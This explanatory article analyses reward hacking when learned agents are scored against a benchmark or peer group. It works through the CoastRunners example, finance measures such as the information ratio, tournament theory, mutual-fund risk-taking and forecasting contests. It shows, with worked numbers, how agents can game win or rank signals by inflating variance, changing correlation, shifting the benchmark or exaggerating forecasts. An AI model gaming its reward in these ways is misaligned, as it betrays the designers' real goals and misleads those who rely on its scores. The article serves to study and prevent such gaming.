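# Reward hacking when performance is measured against a benchmark or a peer group

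## Signals measured against a benchmark, and when they can be exploited

Reward hacking means raising a measured reward in a way that does not serve, or even harms, what the designer wanted to measure. The term is used in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives a number for each, and gradually comes to favour the actions that brought high numbers. Such programs are learned agents, meaning that their behaviour comes from training or search against a score. Designers can seldom write down everything they want from an agent, so they reward a proxy, a quantity that is easy to compute and normally rises when things go well.

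The standard illustration comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Researchers trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, assuming that the game's score was a fair proxy for racing well. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) reports a collection of around 60 such cases. It also points out that a strong algorithm may find an intricate shortcut that a weaker one would miss, so a small error in the reward can matter more as agents improve.

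People respond to targets in much the same way. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once it is a target. In several theoretical accounts, reward hacking is a special case of this law.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define reward hacking relative to a base policy, which is the ordinary behaviour a designer has in mind when choosing the reward. A reward counts as a proxy only if it has a positive correlation, r, with the true reward across the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy does. In their traffic simulator, the proxy is average vehicle speed and the true reward is the negative of total commuting time. The two are correlated under human-like driving.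 The optimised cars blocked the motorway's on-ramps, so traffic already on the motorway ran fast while everyone behind the blockage waited, and the median true reward fell from about -2,280 to about -57,380. Skalse and colleagues had earlier looked for proxies that no optimiser could hack, and found only rescaled copies of the true reward. The base policy makes the definition usable, but also makes it stricter than everyday usage. It excludes a fund manager who raises his score and leaves his clients no better or worse off, although he has hacked his reward in the ordinary sense.

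### Five ways to score against a benchmark

Unlike the boat's score, the fund manager's score is a comparison. Let X be the agent's outcome (a return, a speed, a mark), let B be the benchmark it is compared with, and let D = X - B. The benchmark may be a market index, a reference program, or a peer group, which consists of other agents' outcomes or other samples from the same agent. A benchmark-relative signal is a reward computed from both X and B, and most of those in use take one of five forms.

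| Signal | Formula | A real use |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | D = X - B | A fund's return above its index |
| Ratio | X / B | How many times faster a program runs than a reference program |
| Win or rank | 1 if X > B, otherwise 0; or the place among n | Promotion from among several colleagues |
| Mean over spread | mean(D) / sd(D) | Rating fund managers by their information ratio |
| Group-normalised score | (X - group mean) / group sd | Training language models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which scores each sampled answer against other answers to the same prompt |

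Here sd is the standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely results scatter around their mean.

Finance has the most developed versions. *Morningstar's Performance Measures*, a guide to the fund-rating firm's statistics and their alternatives, calls a fund's monthly return minus its benchmark's the selection return. The average over, say, 36 months shows whether the fund beat its benchmark but not how steadily, so analysts divide it by the standard deviation of the monthly differences to get the information ratio. A fund that beats its index by an average of 0.2 percent a month, with a standard deviation of 1 percent, has a monthly ratio of 0.2, or 0.69 a year after multiplying by the square root of 12. *The Sharpe Ratio and the Information Ratio* (Kidd, 2011) traces this measure to the Sharpe ratio, which is the mean return above the riskless rate divided by the standard deviation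 of that excess return. The information ratio replaces the riskless rate with a market index. Investors now use it to set managers a minimum target as well as to describe performance.

A signal based on rank omits the margin by which one competitor beats another. The classic treatment, *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (Lazear and Rosen, 1981), is a mathematical model of workers who compete for two fixed prizes, one for the winner and one for the loser. Lazear and Rosen had executive pay in mind. A vice-president's salary may triple on the day she becomes president, though her skill presumably does not. They interpret the salary as a prize that motivates everyone still competing for it.

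### Why designers subtract a benchmark

The main attraction of comparison is that it can remove luck from a measure of performance. In *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), Holmström describes an employer who sees only an outcome x = e + ε, where e is the worker's effort and ε (epsilon) is everything outside the worker's control, and so has to base pay on x alone. His informativeness principle holds that adding another signal to the contract has value if and only if it carries extra information about what the worker did, given x. Other workers' results do this whenever the same luck affects them. If the whole industry had a bad year, a colleague's poor figures are evidence about ε and so, indirectly, about e. Holmström points out that x already contains luck and the comparison removes some of it, which is his answer to the objection that comparing colleagues breaks the accounting rule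 that pay should depend only on what a person controls. In an earlier article, *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), he had concluded that competition has no value apart from the information it extracts.

How much luck a subtraction removes follows from the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of a difference:

Var(D) = Var(X) + Var(B) - 2ρ sd(X) sd(B)

The correlation between X and B, written ρ (rho), ranges from -1, when they move in exactly opposite ways, to +1, when they move exactly together. If the agent and the benchmark each have a standard deviation of 20 and ρ = 0.9, the variance of D is 400 + 400 - 720 = 80, so the standard deviation falls from 20 to about 8.9. With ρ = 0, the variance is 800 and the standard deviation rises to 28.3, because subtracting the benchmark only adds its noise to the agent's. When the two standard deviations are equal, subtracting the benchmark reduces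 the noise only if ρ is above 0.5.

Lazear and Rosen make the same point by splitting each worker's luck into a private part with variance σ² and a common part with variance τ² (τ is not their notation). A worker paid by individual output faces a variance of σ² + τ². In a contest between two workers, the common part cancels but both private parts remain, so the variance is 2σ². The contest is therefore less noisy exactly when τ² exceeds σ². Without any common luck, a fixed standard is better than an opponent because the opponent's private luck adds noise.

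A designer can also subtract only a fraction of B. The fraction ρ sd(X)/sd(B) minimises the variance and leaves (1 - ρ²)Var(X), which is never more than the original variance. Fund analysts do something similar when they fit a benchmark to a fund. The procedure in *Morningstar's Performance Measures* searches for the mix of index funds that moved most like the fund, meaning the one with the smallest standard deviation of monthly differences. The guide acknowledges that this mix comes from the same months on which the fund is then judged, and that nobody could have identified it in advance.

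Comparison has two further practical advantages. Nalebuff and Stiglitz stress in *Prizes and incentives* that relative pay adjusts automatically when conditions change for everyone, so nobody has to reset the target after a boom or a slump. It is also often easier to see who performed better than to measure how much each person produced. Lazear and Rosen note that firms tend to pay salesmen, whose output is easy to count, by the piece, while executives, whose output is hard to count, compete for promotion.

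Reinforcement learning has a similar device, called the baseline. A policy-gradient method, one of the main ways of training an agent, samples an action a and multiplies the reward G that follows by ∇log π(a), where π(a) is the current probability of a. The vector ∇log π(a) is the direction in which the agent's parameters must move to make a more probable. Averaged over many samples, these products point towards higher reward. Subtracting a baseline b from every reward changes the average by b times the sum of π(a)∇log π(a) over all actions. That sum equals the sum of ∇π(a), which is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. The average direction of learning therefore stays the same, provided b does not depend on the action just sampled. The individual steps are less noisy if b is close to the reward the agent could expect anyway.

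### The harmless case

A similar condition settles when a benchmark-relative reward is safe to optimise. Suppose the reward is R = k + cD, where k and c are constants and c is positive, and suppose the benchmark is exogenous, meaning that nothing the agent does changes the probabilities of B's values. Write E for the expected value, and π for the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions. Then

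E[R under π] = k + c E[X under π] - c E[B]

Only the middle term depends on π, so the policy with the highest expected reward also has the highest expected X. Comparing X with the benchmark therefore does not change which policy is best. This holds even if X and B are not independent, because the mean of a difference always equals the difference of the means. The agent may be able to choose its variance or its correlation with the benchmark, but changing these alone does not raise its expected reward.

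The proof has two limits. It compares R with X, so any flaw in X carries over to R. In CoastRunners, for example, circling in the lagoon is still the best plan after a rival boat's score is subtracted. The proof also applies only to agents that maximise expected reward. A risk-averse employee on the same linear contract would also care about the spread of D.

A trading system from 2026 applies the proof almost to the letter. Neagu, Khan and Kosseim (2026), in *CLaC @ FinMMEval 2026 Task 3*, entered a competition in which a program decides once a day whether to hold Bitcoin or Tesla shares, to stay out, or to bet on a fall. They trained four standard reinforcement-learning algorithms with the reward

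r = log(V today / V yesterday) - log(c today / c yesterday)

where V is the value of the agent's portfolio and c the closing price of the asset. Buying on the first day and holding earns exactly zero. Added up over an episode, the daily rewards give the logarithm of the agent's final wealth relative to the buy-and-hold investor's. Neagu and colleagues assume a price-taker, an agent whose trades do not move the market, and from this they derive that the excess-return reward has the same best policies as the plain return. In a simulator that replays historical prices the assumption holds by construction. A fund large enough to move the price of what it buys would break it.

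The results over 256 test days up to April 2026 were mixed. On Tesla, buy-and-hold returned 16.45 percent. Two of the algorithms, DDPG and DQL, beat that with 54.96 and 52.62 percent, while PG and PPO trailed it with 13.96 and 2.54 percent. Bitcoin fell by 34.27 percent, and all four algorithms did better, but only DDPG made a gain, of 1.58 percent. DQL lost 23 percent of its money on Bitcoin while beating the benchmark by 11 points, which is bad for the investor but is not reward hacking. Since every agent trained on the excess return, and each asset supplied only one stretch of history, the effect of the reward cannot be separated from that of the algorithms or of chance.

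Neagu and colleagues also claim that subtracting the market's move makes the reward less noisy, but they demonstrate this only for an agent that holds the asset, where the market's move cancels completely. An agent that stays out has a plain reward of zero and an excess reward of minus the market's move, so the subtraction adds noise. For an agent that bets on a fall, ρ is -1, and by the variance formula the excess reward has roughly four times the variance of the plain reward. If an untrained agent picked the three positions equally often, the variance of its daily reward would rise from about two-thirds of the market's variance to about five-thirds. The subtraction leaves the best policy unchanged, as proved, but whether it makes training smoother depends on how much of the time the agent holds the asset.

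The correlation ρ in these calculations links the agent's outcome to the benchmark's, whereas the r of Laidlaw and colleagues links a proxy to the true reward. r can fall as ρ rises. Suppose X is the true reward and D is the proxy, with sd(X) and sd(B) both 20 as before. The correlation between D and X is then (sd(X) - ρ sd(B))/sd(D), which is 0.71 when ρ is 0 and 0.22 when ρ is 0.9. When the benchmark tracks the agent closely, the difference therefore looks like a poor proxy for X, yet in the harmless case an agent can optimise it without any loss.

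### Where the proof stops holding

Each assumption, once dropped, opens a way to raise the signal without doing the task better.

The first property is linearity, which only the plain difference in the table has outright. A win signal gives the same credit for a margin of 0.1 as for a margin of 50, so the mean of X no longer determines the expected reward. The variance, the correlation with B and the whole shape of the outcome distribution also matter. Lazear and Rosen's tournament model avoids this problem by assuming, in a footnote, that the worker cannot choose the variance of output, but learned agents usually can. Dividing by sd(D), or by the standard deviation of a group, lets the agent improve its score by changing the denominator.

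The proof does not carry over directly to ratios. Suppose the market is equally likely to halve or double, so that B is 0.5 or 2 for each unit invested. An agent that keeps its money in cash has X = 1 in both cases, and its average ratio X/B is (2 + 0.5)/2 = 1.25. A better agent, which beats the market by 10 percent in both cases, ends with 0.55 or 2.2. Its average wealth is higher (1.375 against 1), but its average ratio is lower (1.1 against 1.25), because averaging the ratio gives extra weight to the cases where the benchmark did badly. Taking logarithms, as Neagu and colleagues did, turns the ratio into a difference, and the proof then holds with log X in place of X.

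The agent may also be able to influence the benchmark. E[B] is then no longer a constant, and a policy that lowers B by 5 earns as much as one that raises X by 5. Holmström warns that when people who work together are also compared with each other, cooperation suffers or they collude. He adds that it would generally be unwise to remove the effect of the oil price entirely from oil executives' pay, because the executives partly control how exposed the company is to oil, and removing it would distort their investment decisions. In machine learning, Krakovna and colleagues observe that designers commonly assume an agent cannot affect its own task specification, which is true in a sealed simulator but false for an agent acting in the world. When the peer group consists of the agent's own samples, as in GRPO, training the agent also shifts the benchmark.

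Finally, somebody may choose which results count. The proof is about the average of D over all outcomes, so it doesn't apply to a score computed from selected periods or against a benchmark picked afterwards. If a manager with no skill picks the best of ten independent periods, and D is normally distributed around zero, the chosen period will on average show an outperformance of about 1.5 standard deviations. Kidd notes that managers can get favourable information ratios by including or omitting particular periods. The choice of index also has an effect. She cites a finding by Goodwin that managers measured against the S&P 500 had lower ratios than those measured against the Russell 1000, another index of large American companies.

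### The normal model

Much of the analysis of win signals uses one small model. Assume that D follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, as it does whenever X and B are jointly normal. The probability that the agent beats the benchmark is then

P(X > B) = Φ(mean(D) / sd(D))

P stands for probability, and mean(D) is the agent's average lead, which is negative if the agent tends to lag. Φ (capital phi) is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so Φ(z) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is below z. The formula follows from measuring D in standard deviations from its mean. The agent wins when this standardised value is above -mean(D)/sd(D). Because the normal distribution is symmetric, this is as likely as the value being below mean(D)/sd(D), which has probability Φ(mean(D)/sd(D)). Some useful values are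 Φ(0) = 0.50, Φ(0.5) = 0.69, Φ(1) = 0.84 and Φ(-1) = 0.16.

With the earlier numbers, the agent leads its benchmark by 5 points on average, and both have a standard deviation of 20. The agent wins 71 percent of the time if ρ is 0.9 and 57 percent if ρ is 0, although its own results are the same in both cases. When the two have nearly equal average performance, one extra point of average performance adds about 4.5 percentage points to the agent's chance of winning if ρ is 0.9, but only 1.4 if ρ is 0. Lazear and Rosen care about this incentive, which explains why a designer who wants effort looks for a benchmark affected by the same luck as the agent.

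The quantity inside the brackets is the information ratio. If D is normal, ranking agents by information ratio gives the same order as ranking them by how often they beat the benchmark. Kidd cautions that the ratio suits normally distributed returns and not lopsided ones, and the win probability formula has the same limit. When the formula holds, an agent can win more often in two ways. It can raise mean(D), which against an exogenous benchmark means doing the task better. Or it can change sd(D), which depends on the agent's own variance and its correlation with the benchmark, both often much easier to alter than its skill.

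## Changing variance to win a rank or pass a threshold

A rank signal doesn't depend on margins, so an agent that usually falls short can win more often by making its results less predictable. Suppose the scores of a large peer group are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the top tenth win. The benchmark is then the peers' 90th percentile, 1.28. An agent with a mean of -0.5 must exceed its average by 1.78 to win. With a standard deviation of 1, it does so with probability Φ(-1.78), about 0.04. If its standard deviation rises to 3 and its mean stays at -0.5, the same gap is only 0.59 standard deviations, and the probability rises to Φ(-0.59), about 0.28.

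If it kept its standard deviation at 1, the agent would have to raise its mean by 1.19, to 0.69, to win that often. The gamble instead raises the probability of a result below -3 from 0.6 percent to 20 percent. The signal does not reflect this added risk, because a score of -3 counts as a loss just as a score of 1.2 does. The agent could even accept a lower mean in exchange for the extra variance. At a standard deviation of 3, its mean could fall to -4.06 before its win rate dropped back to its starting level. A gamble that lowers the mean in this way is reward hacking even under the strict definition of Laidlaw and colleagues.

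Under the normal model, training an agent to win more often can lead it to increase its variance. If m is the agent's mean, s its standard deviation and t the threshold, its chance of winning is Φ((m - t)/s). Differentiating shows that a small increase in s raises this chance (t - m)/s times as much as an equal increase in m. In the example, that ratio starts at 1.78. If the mean and spread are equally easy to change, a training method that follows the gradient of the win rate will therefore widen the spread faster than it raises the mean whenever the agent is more than one standard deviation below the threshold. Once the mean passes the threshold, training narrows the spread. Increasing variance alone can bring a trailing agent's chance of winning close to 50 percent, but never above it. These results are derived from the model, not from observing a trained system.

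### Why one half is the dividing line

Gaba, Tsetlin and Winkler (2004), in *Modifying Variability and Correlations in Winner-Take-All Contests*, analyse contests in which a fixed proportion of contestants win. They find that a riskier distribution of performance is better when fewer than half win, and a less risky one is better when more than half win.

The reason is easiest to see when all contestants start with the same symmetric distribution, so that each contestant's mean is also the median of the field. If fewer than half win, the winning threshold is above the median, and a contestant has to do unusually well to reach it. Spreading out its results puts more of them above the threshold. If more than half win, the threshold is below the median and a contestant loses only by doing unusually badly, so spreading out its results adds losses. If exactly half win, the threshold is at the contestant's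 mean. Half of a symmetric distribution is above its mean however wide it is, so variance makes no difference.

The table shows one contestant's chance of winning when she changes her standard deviation and everyone else in a large field keeps theirs at 1. All contestants have a mean of 0.

| Share of contestants who win | Standard deviation 0.5 | Standard deviation 1 | Standard deviation 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
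| 10% | 0.5% | 10% | 26% |
| 25% | 9% | 25% | 37% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 75% | 91% | 75% | 63% |
| 90% | 99.5% | 90% | 74% |

Gaba and colleagues also consider what happens when everybody can make the same change. If few win, choosing the riskier distribution is a dominant strategy, meaning that it is the best choice whatever the others do. If every contestant in the first row doubles her standard deviation, the threshold doubles to 2.56 and each again has a 10 percent chance of winning. Anyone who then returned to a standard deviation of 1 would win only 0.5 percent of the time. The organiser gets the same average performance with twice the spread. Gaba and colleagues also find that lowering one's correlation with the other contestants helps when few win.

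### Playing from behind and from ahead

The dividing line of one half applies to contestants of equal ability. When abilities differ, whether an agent should raise or lower its variance depends on which side of the threshold its own mean is on. In the top-tenth contest, an agent with a mean of 2 is above the threshold of 1.28 and should reduce its variance, even though only a tenth of the field wins. In a contest of several rounds, an agent can move from one side to the other as results come in. Tsetlin, Gaba and Winkler (2004), in *Strategic Choice of Variability in Multiround Contests and Contests with Handicaps*, conclude that a contestant should maximise variability in a weak position, whether because of a low mean, a high handicap or poor earlier results, and minimise it in a strong one. In some contests, an intermediate level is best for a contestant who is neither far ahead nor far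 behind.

Suppose two contestants have one round left, one leads by 1 point, and each can choose a standard deviation between 0.5 and 2 for their score in that round. If both choose 0.5, the trailing contestant wins 8 percent of the time. Switching to 2 raises that contestant's chance to 31 percent. The leader does best at 0.5 whatever the trailing contestant chooses.

A leader with more than one rival sometimes has a better chance of winning by taking risks than by playing safe. Chen, Hughson and Stoughton (2024), in *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments*, show this in a mathematical model with two periods, a single prize and equally skilled managers who can add risk without penalty up to a limit. The leader has to beat the best of the others, and with more rivals it is more likely that one of them gets lucky. Suppose two rivals are level with each other, each with a standard deviation of 1.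 A leader who is 0.3 ahead wins 38 percent of the time if she takes no risk and 42 percent if she takes as much as they do, so she should keep gambling. With a lead of 1, she wins 71 percent of the time if she plays safe and 63 percent if she gambles. In the first period, when nobody leads, all the managers take the maximum risk, partly because whoever gets ahead can then cut risk to protect the lead.

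Taylor (2003), in *Risk-taking behavior in mutual fund tournaments*, predicted the opposite, that in a contest between two funds the leader takes more risk than the fund behind. As Chen and colleagues describe his model, each fund chooses between a risky and a riskless alternative, and the risk is systematic, so it comes from the market as a whole. In the models above, the outcome of each contestant's gamble depends on its own luck. When both funds can buy only the same risky asset, the leader can protect its lead by holding whatever the other fund holds, which may well be the risky asset.

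A small game with these ingredients produces Taylor's reversal. The leader is 5 points ahead, and the market's return above cash has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 15. If both funds hold the same thing, the lead survives. If only the trailing fund holds the market, it wins when the market beats cash by more than 5 points, which happens half the time. If only the trailing fund holds cash, it wins when the market trails cash by more than 5 points, which happens a quarter of the time. The leader wants to match and the trailing fund wants to differ, so both choose at random to avoid being predictable. In equilibrium the leader holds the market two-thirds of the time, because the trailing fund is more likely to win by holding the market alone than by holding cash alone. The trailing fund holds the market one-third of the time. The reversal depends on the market's positive average return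 above cash as well as on the shared asset. It also disappears if the trailing fund can find a private gamble. Chen and colleagues show that a trailing fund gains nothing from choosing systematic risk over private risk, since the leader can copy systematic risk.

### What mutual fund managers did

Mutual funds resemble such a contest because investors move their money to the top performers. In Chen and colleagues' data, the best-performing 5 percent of funds grew by nearly 12 percent from new money over the following year. Managers earn fees in proportion to the assets they manage, so finishing near the top pays much more than finishing slightly above the middle.

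*Of Tournaments and Temptations* (Brown, Harlow and Starks, 1996) started this literature. It followed 334 growth-oriented funds from 1976 to 1991, divided them by their mid-year standing, and compared how much the volatility of their returns changed in the remaining months. Funds on course to lose raised their volatility more than those on course to win. The effect became stronger as the industry grew and investors paid more attention to performance, which fits an incentive-based explanation.

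Busse (2001), in *Another Look at Mutual Fund Tournaments*, repeated the comparison with daily returns, and the effect disappeared. A standard deviation estimated from six monthly returns, all that half a year provides, is typically off by about a third, compared with about 6 percent for one estimated from some 125 daily returns. Noise alone would not favour either group, but Busse also found a bias in the monthly estimates. When a good day tends to follow a good day, monthly returns vary more than the daily ones would imply, so a change in this day-to-day persistence can look like a change in risk.

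A different bias may explain why later results conflicted. According to Schwarz (2012), in *Mutual Fund Tournaments*, sorting funds by their first-half returns also sorts them by their first-half risk. In a rising market, for example, risky funds are more likely to be among the winners. Unusually high risk tends to fall back towards normal afterwards, so the winners seem to be cutting risk deliberately even if no manager is. After correcting for this, Schwarz found that managers who were behind raised their risk, whatever the market had done in the first half.

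Chen and colleagues tested their model on daily returns for 58,419 fund-years between 1999 and 2022. They ranked each fund within its investment style and called the top fifth leaders and the bottom fifth trailers. In the second half of the year, leaders cut their annualised volatility by 0.42 percentage points relative to the middle group. Trailers cut theirs by 0.34 points, although in the model they should keep taking the maximum risk. The difference between the two groups was small compared with the average fund's volatility of 20 percent, but it widened towards the end of the year. In December, leaders' volatility was 0.82 points lower relative to the middle group, while the trailers' reduction faded.

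Their main evidence is that volatility falls more for funds with larger leads, by 0.63 points for each extra point of lead. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a lead of 10 points, but leads of that size are rare. At mid-year the median leader was 1.5 points above the cut-off for the top fifth and the fund at the 95th percentile was 3.4 points above it, which implies that their volatility differed by about 1.1 points. Schwarz's mean reversion could produce part of this pattern, because funds with extreme results at either end are likely to have taken unusual risks in the first half. Chen and colleagues reply that the effect remains when they remove market-wide sources of risk and that it is clearly larger for leaders than for trailers. Mean reversion alone can't easily explain this asymmetry, but it is still unclear how much of the effect is deliberate.

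Other samples show no consistent pattern. *Termination Risk, Multiple Managers and Mutual Fund Tournaments*, which covers 1992 to 1999, reports that funds just below the top had the strongest incentive to add risk, while those at the top tended to lock in their positions. Fear of dismissal seemed to restrain managers who were doing badly. *Tournaments in the UK Mutual Fund Industry* (Jans and Otten, 2005) reports that, among 422 British funds, mid-year losers raised their risk more between 1990 and 1996, while mid-year winners raised it more between 1997 and 2003. *Fund Family Tournament and Performance Consequences* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues) reports that winners raised risk more when British managers at the same company competed with each other. *Mutual Fund Tournaments* (Melton, Zorn and DeFusco) reports no tournament behaviour among global and international funds. Some of these reversals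 may be rational, since in Basak and Makarov's model in *Difference in Interim Performance and Risk Taking with Short-Sale Constraints*, limits on betting against shares lead interim winners to choose more volatile portfolios.

Fund managers respond to their standing, but the direction of their response varies with the sample and the method. They also worry about losing their jobs, which the simplest models leave out. No similar worry restrains an agent trained only on a win signal, so the fund evidence may understate how much such an agent would change its variance to win.

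### Risk in place of effort

A gamble may substitute for effort as well as skill. Hvide's 2002 model drops Lazear and Rosen's assumption that workers cannot choose the variance of their output. According to *Evidence Gathering under Competitive and Noncompetitive Rewards* (Brookins, Brown and Ryvkin, 2024), the model predicts that contestants for a single prize choose maximal risk and zero effort, however large the prize.

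Two equal contestants who both work hard and take moderate risks each win half the time. One of them could stop working and take a gamble so large that his lack of preparation hardly affects the result. He would still win about half the time, without the effort. If nothing limits or penalizes risk, no outcome in which both work is stable. When risk is limited, effort can still improve a contestant's chances, though by less as risk grows. If results are normally distributed, doubling the spread of both contestants' results halves the return on effort.

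Subjects in laboratory experiments follow this logic only in part. Brookins and colleagues cite an experiment by Nieken (2010) in which subjects worked less when the contest was noisier, as predicted, but did not choose the highest risk. In their own experiment, subjects guessed whether most of 15 cards were red or green. They could gather evidence first, which made each guess safer but left fewer resources for further guesses. Pay by rank led to less evidence-gathering than non-competitive pay when subjects saw both their peers' strategies and scores, but to more when they had no information about their peers.

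Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin (2025), in *Choosing Your Own Luck*, reach a much more favourable conclusion about effort. Their contestants choose an effort x and may add any noise with mean zero, as long as the final output cannot fall below zero. In the 2022 version, Kim and colleagues call this floor a stop-loss restriction and identify it as the crucial element missing from Hvide's model.

When output cannot be negative, more effort lets a contestant take better gambles. A contestant with effort x has an average output of x, so the probability of reaching a level y is at most x/y. With no effort, output is always zero. Suppose two contestants compete for a prize worth 1, and effort x reduces a contestant's gain by x². In equilibrium, each chooses x = 0.5 and then a gamble that spreads output evenly between 0 and 1. Against such an opponent, a contestant with effort x (up to 1) wins with probability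 at most x, so her expected gain is at most x - x², which is highest at x = 0.5.

Kim and colleagues prove that, for a wide range of cost functions, giving the whole prize to the winner maximises expected effort. But if the cost of effort rises at an increasing rate, as with x² here, the 2022 version shows that effort is the same however the organiser divides the prize money among the ranks, so a winner-take-all prize does no better than any other division. It also makes output more variable, and Kim and colleagues accept that an organiser who dislikes variability may prefer to share the prize.

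Whether the added variance is a fault depends on the organiser's purpose. *Reward Design in Risk-Taking Contests* (Nutz and Zhang, 2021) models a contest in which each player watches a private random process, decides when to stop it, and receives a prize according to the rank of the level reached. The process ends if it hits zero. More unequal prizes lead to a riskier equilibrium. An organiser who will use only the winning entry, as in an architecture competition, does best with a single prize. But if the process tends to drift downwards, gambling for longer lowers the average level reached. A risk-averse organiser who cares about the average player then does better with more equal prizes.

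### Exaggeration in forecasting tournaments

Forecasting seems well protected against this kind of gambling because the usual scoring rules reward honesty. The quadratic score gives a penalty of (1 - r)² if an event happens and r² if it does not, where r is the probability the forecaster announced. If the true probability is p, the expected penalty is p(1 - p) + (r - p)², which is smallest when r equals p. A forecaster whose pay falls in proportion to the penalty therefore maximizes her expected pay by reporting what she believes.

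A prize for first place changes this. Suppose 100 forecasters predict 20 independent events, and all of them know that each event has a probability of 0.7. If they all report 0.7, they tie, and each has a 1 percent chance of the prize. A forecaster who reports 0.8 every time instead will have the best score outright if at least 16 of the events happen, which has a probability of 24 percent. His forecasts are slightly worse, since his expected total penalty rises from 4.2 to 4.4, but he is 24 times as likely to win. Identical rivals are unusually easy to beat, and reporting 0.71 would work even better against them. In a real tournament, honest forecasts differ and some do well by luck, so a contestant may have to exaggerate more to win.

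Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2018), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, propose to replace the rule that the highest score wins with a lottery. Let S be one minus the quadratic penalty, so that it is between 0 and 1. With n forecasters, each wins with probability

(1 + own S - average S of the others) / n

These probabilities add up to 1. Each forecaster's chance of the prize now rises linearly with her own score, as in the harmless case, so the honest report that maximises her expected score also maximises that chance. If the prize in the example were awarded this way on a single event, reporting 0.8 would lower the chance of winning from 1 percent to 0.99 percent.

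This lottery gives skill little weight, because no forecaster's chance of winning can exceed 2/n. For contests with many events, Witkowski and colleagues therefore hold a separate lottery for each event and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. This again ranks the forecasters, but a forecaster can affect her rank only through her chance of winning each lottery, and exaggeration lowers that chance. As the number of events grows, the probability that the best forecaster wins approaches 1. Honesty is guaranteed only if the outcome of one event does not change a forecaster's beliefs about the others.

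### Language models and trained agents

There is little direct evidence that trained systems take more risk when ranked. Neagu and colleagues' trading programs entered a competition, but they were trained on a linear reward rather than on their rank, so their results don't show how ranking affects risk-taking.

The closest measurements come from poker. In *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026) had six language models play no-limit Texas Hold'em, first at tables with six copies of the same model and then at mixed tables, for 30 sessions of 100 hands in each setting. The models differed consistently in how often they chose to enter a hand. When playing copies of themselves, the most cautious model entered about 18 percent of hands and the most aggressive, GPT-5.4, about 45 percent. Most models kept their habits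 at the mixed tables, where GPT-5.4 won 31 percent of the hands and the cautious Gemini 3.1 Pro won 8 percent.

Rong and colleagues also gave one player fewer chips than the rest. Most models became more careful in that position, whereas a contestant who is behind in a race for first place should gamble. This does not contradict the theory, because the outcomes measured were chips and hands won. A player who wants to keep her chips has no threshold to reach and so no reason to seek variance. How often a model enters hands also measures the variance of its results only indirectly. A direct test would train the same agent once on the difference D and once on the win signal, against the same opponents, and compare the mean and spread of its outcomes.

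## Copying the benchmark or departing from it

An agent can also change its chance of winning without changing its own mean or variance, by choosing how closely its results follow the benchmark's. A fund manager who sells shares in her index and buys equally volatile ones outside it may keep the same average return and volatility, but her gains and losses no longer come in the same months as the index's.

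Under the normal model, the agent wins with probability Φ(mean(D)/sd(D)). If X and B both have a standard deviation of 1, the standard deviation of their difference D is √(2 - 2ρ), which depends only on their correlation ρ.

| ρ | sd(D) | Chance of winning with a mean lead of 0.5 | Chance of winning with a mean deficit of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| -1 | 2.00 | 60% | 40% |
| 0 | 1.41 | 64% | 36% |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 69% | 31% |
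| 0.9 | 0.45 | 87% | 13% |
| 0.99 | 0.14 | 99.98% | 0.02% |

An agent that is better on average should copy the benchmark, because copying makes luck less likely to reverse its lead. Increasing ρ from 0 to 0.9 raises its chance of winning from 0.64 to 0.87. To win that often at ρ = 0, it would need a lead of 1.58, more than three times what it has. An agent that is worse on average should depart from the benchmark, since the same increase in ρ would cut its chance of winning from 0.36 to 0.13.

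Copying can improve an agent's chance of winning even when it makes the agent perform worse. At ρ = 0.9, a lead of 0.16 is enough to win 64 percent of the time, so the better agent could give up two-thirds of its lead to copy and still win as often as it did at ρ = 0. This kind of hacking is also hard to notice. A change in variance shows up in the agent's own record, but within each column of the table, the agent's results follow the same bell curve in every row. A supervisor has to compare X with B, outcome by outcome, to see any change.

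### Few winners and many winners

Gaba and colleagues extend the argument to a field of contestants whose results are jointly normal. The threshold is one half, as it was for variance: a contestant should lower her correlation with the others when fewer than half the contestants win, and stay correlated with them when more than half win.

Suppose that in a large field, every contestant's score has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and shared luck gives each pair of scores a correlation of 0.5. If the top tenth win, each contestant has a 10 percent chance. A contestant who swaps her shared luck for the same amount of private luck wins 23 percent of the time, because shared luck also raises her rivals' scores and thus the winning threshold, while private luck raises only her own. If the top nine-tenths win, the same swap lowers her chance from 90 to 77 percent. If she instead replaces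 private luck with shared luck until her correlation with each rival reaches 0.64, she wins only 3 percent of the time in the first contest but 97 percent in the second.

This works against the designer, because Holmström's case for comparing workers depends on their sharing luck, and a contest with few winners rewards them for sharing less of it. If everyone in the top-tenth contest switches to luck that no one else shares, each again has a 10 percent chance of winning, but the comparison no longer filters out any luck.

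In daily fantasy sports, participants pay to enter line-ups of real athletes, and the line-ups that score best win money. *How to Play Fantasy Sports Strategically (and Win)* models what other participants will choose and uses that model to construct entries, both for top-heavy contests and for double-ups, in which roughly half the field doubles its stake. It relates the problem to outperforming a random benchmark.

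A participant who can submit many line-ups also has to consider how correlated they are. *Picking Winners in Daily Fantasy Sports Using Integer Programming* (2016) points out that line-ups that are individually slightly weaker but less correlated may offer a better chance of at least one win. If ten line-ups each have a 10 percent chance of winning but always win or lose together, the chance of at least one win is 10 percent, compared with 57 percent for ten independent line-ups that each have an 8 percent chance.

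### Doing well when the benchmark does badly

When agents are scored by the ratio of their outcome to the benchmark B, the correlation between the two affects their expected score, even when rank doesn't affect rewards. Suppose B is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and three agents all have a mean outcome of 2.

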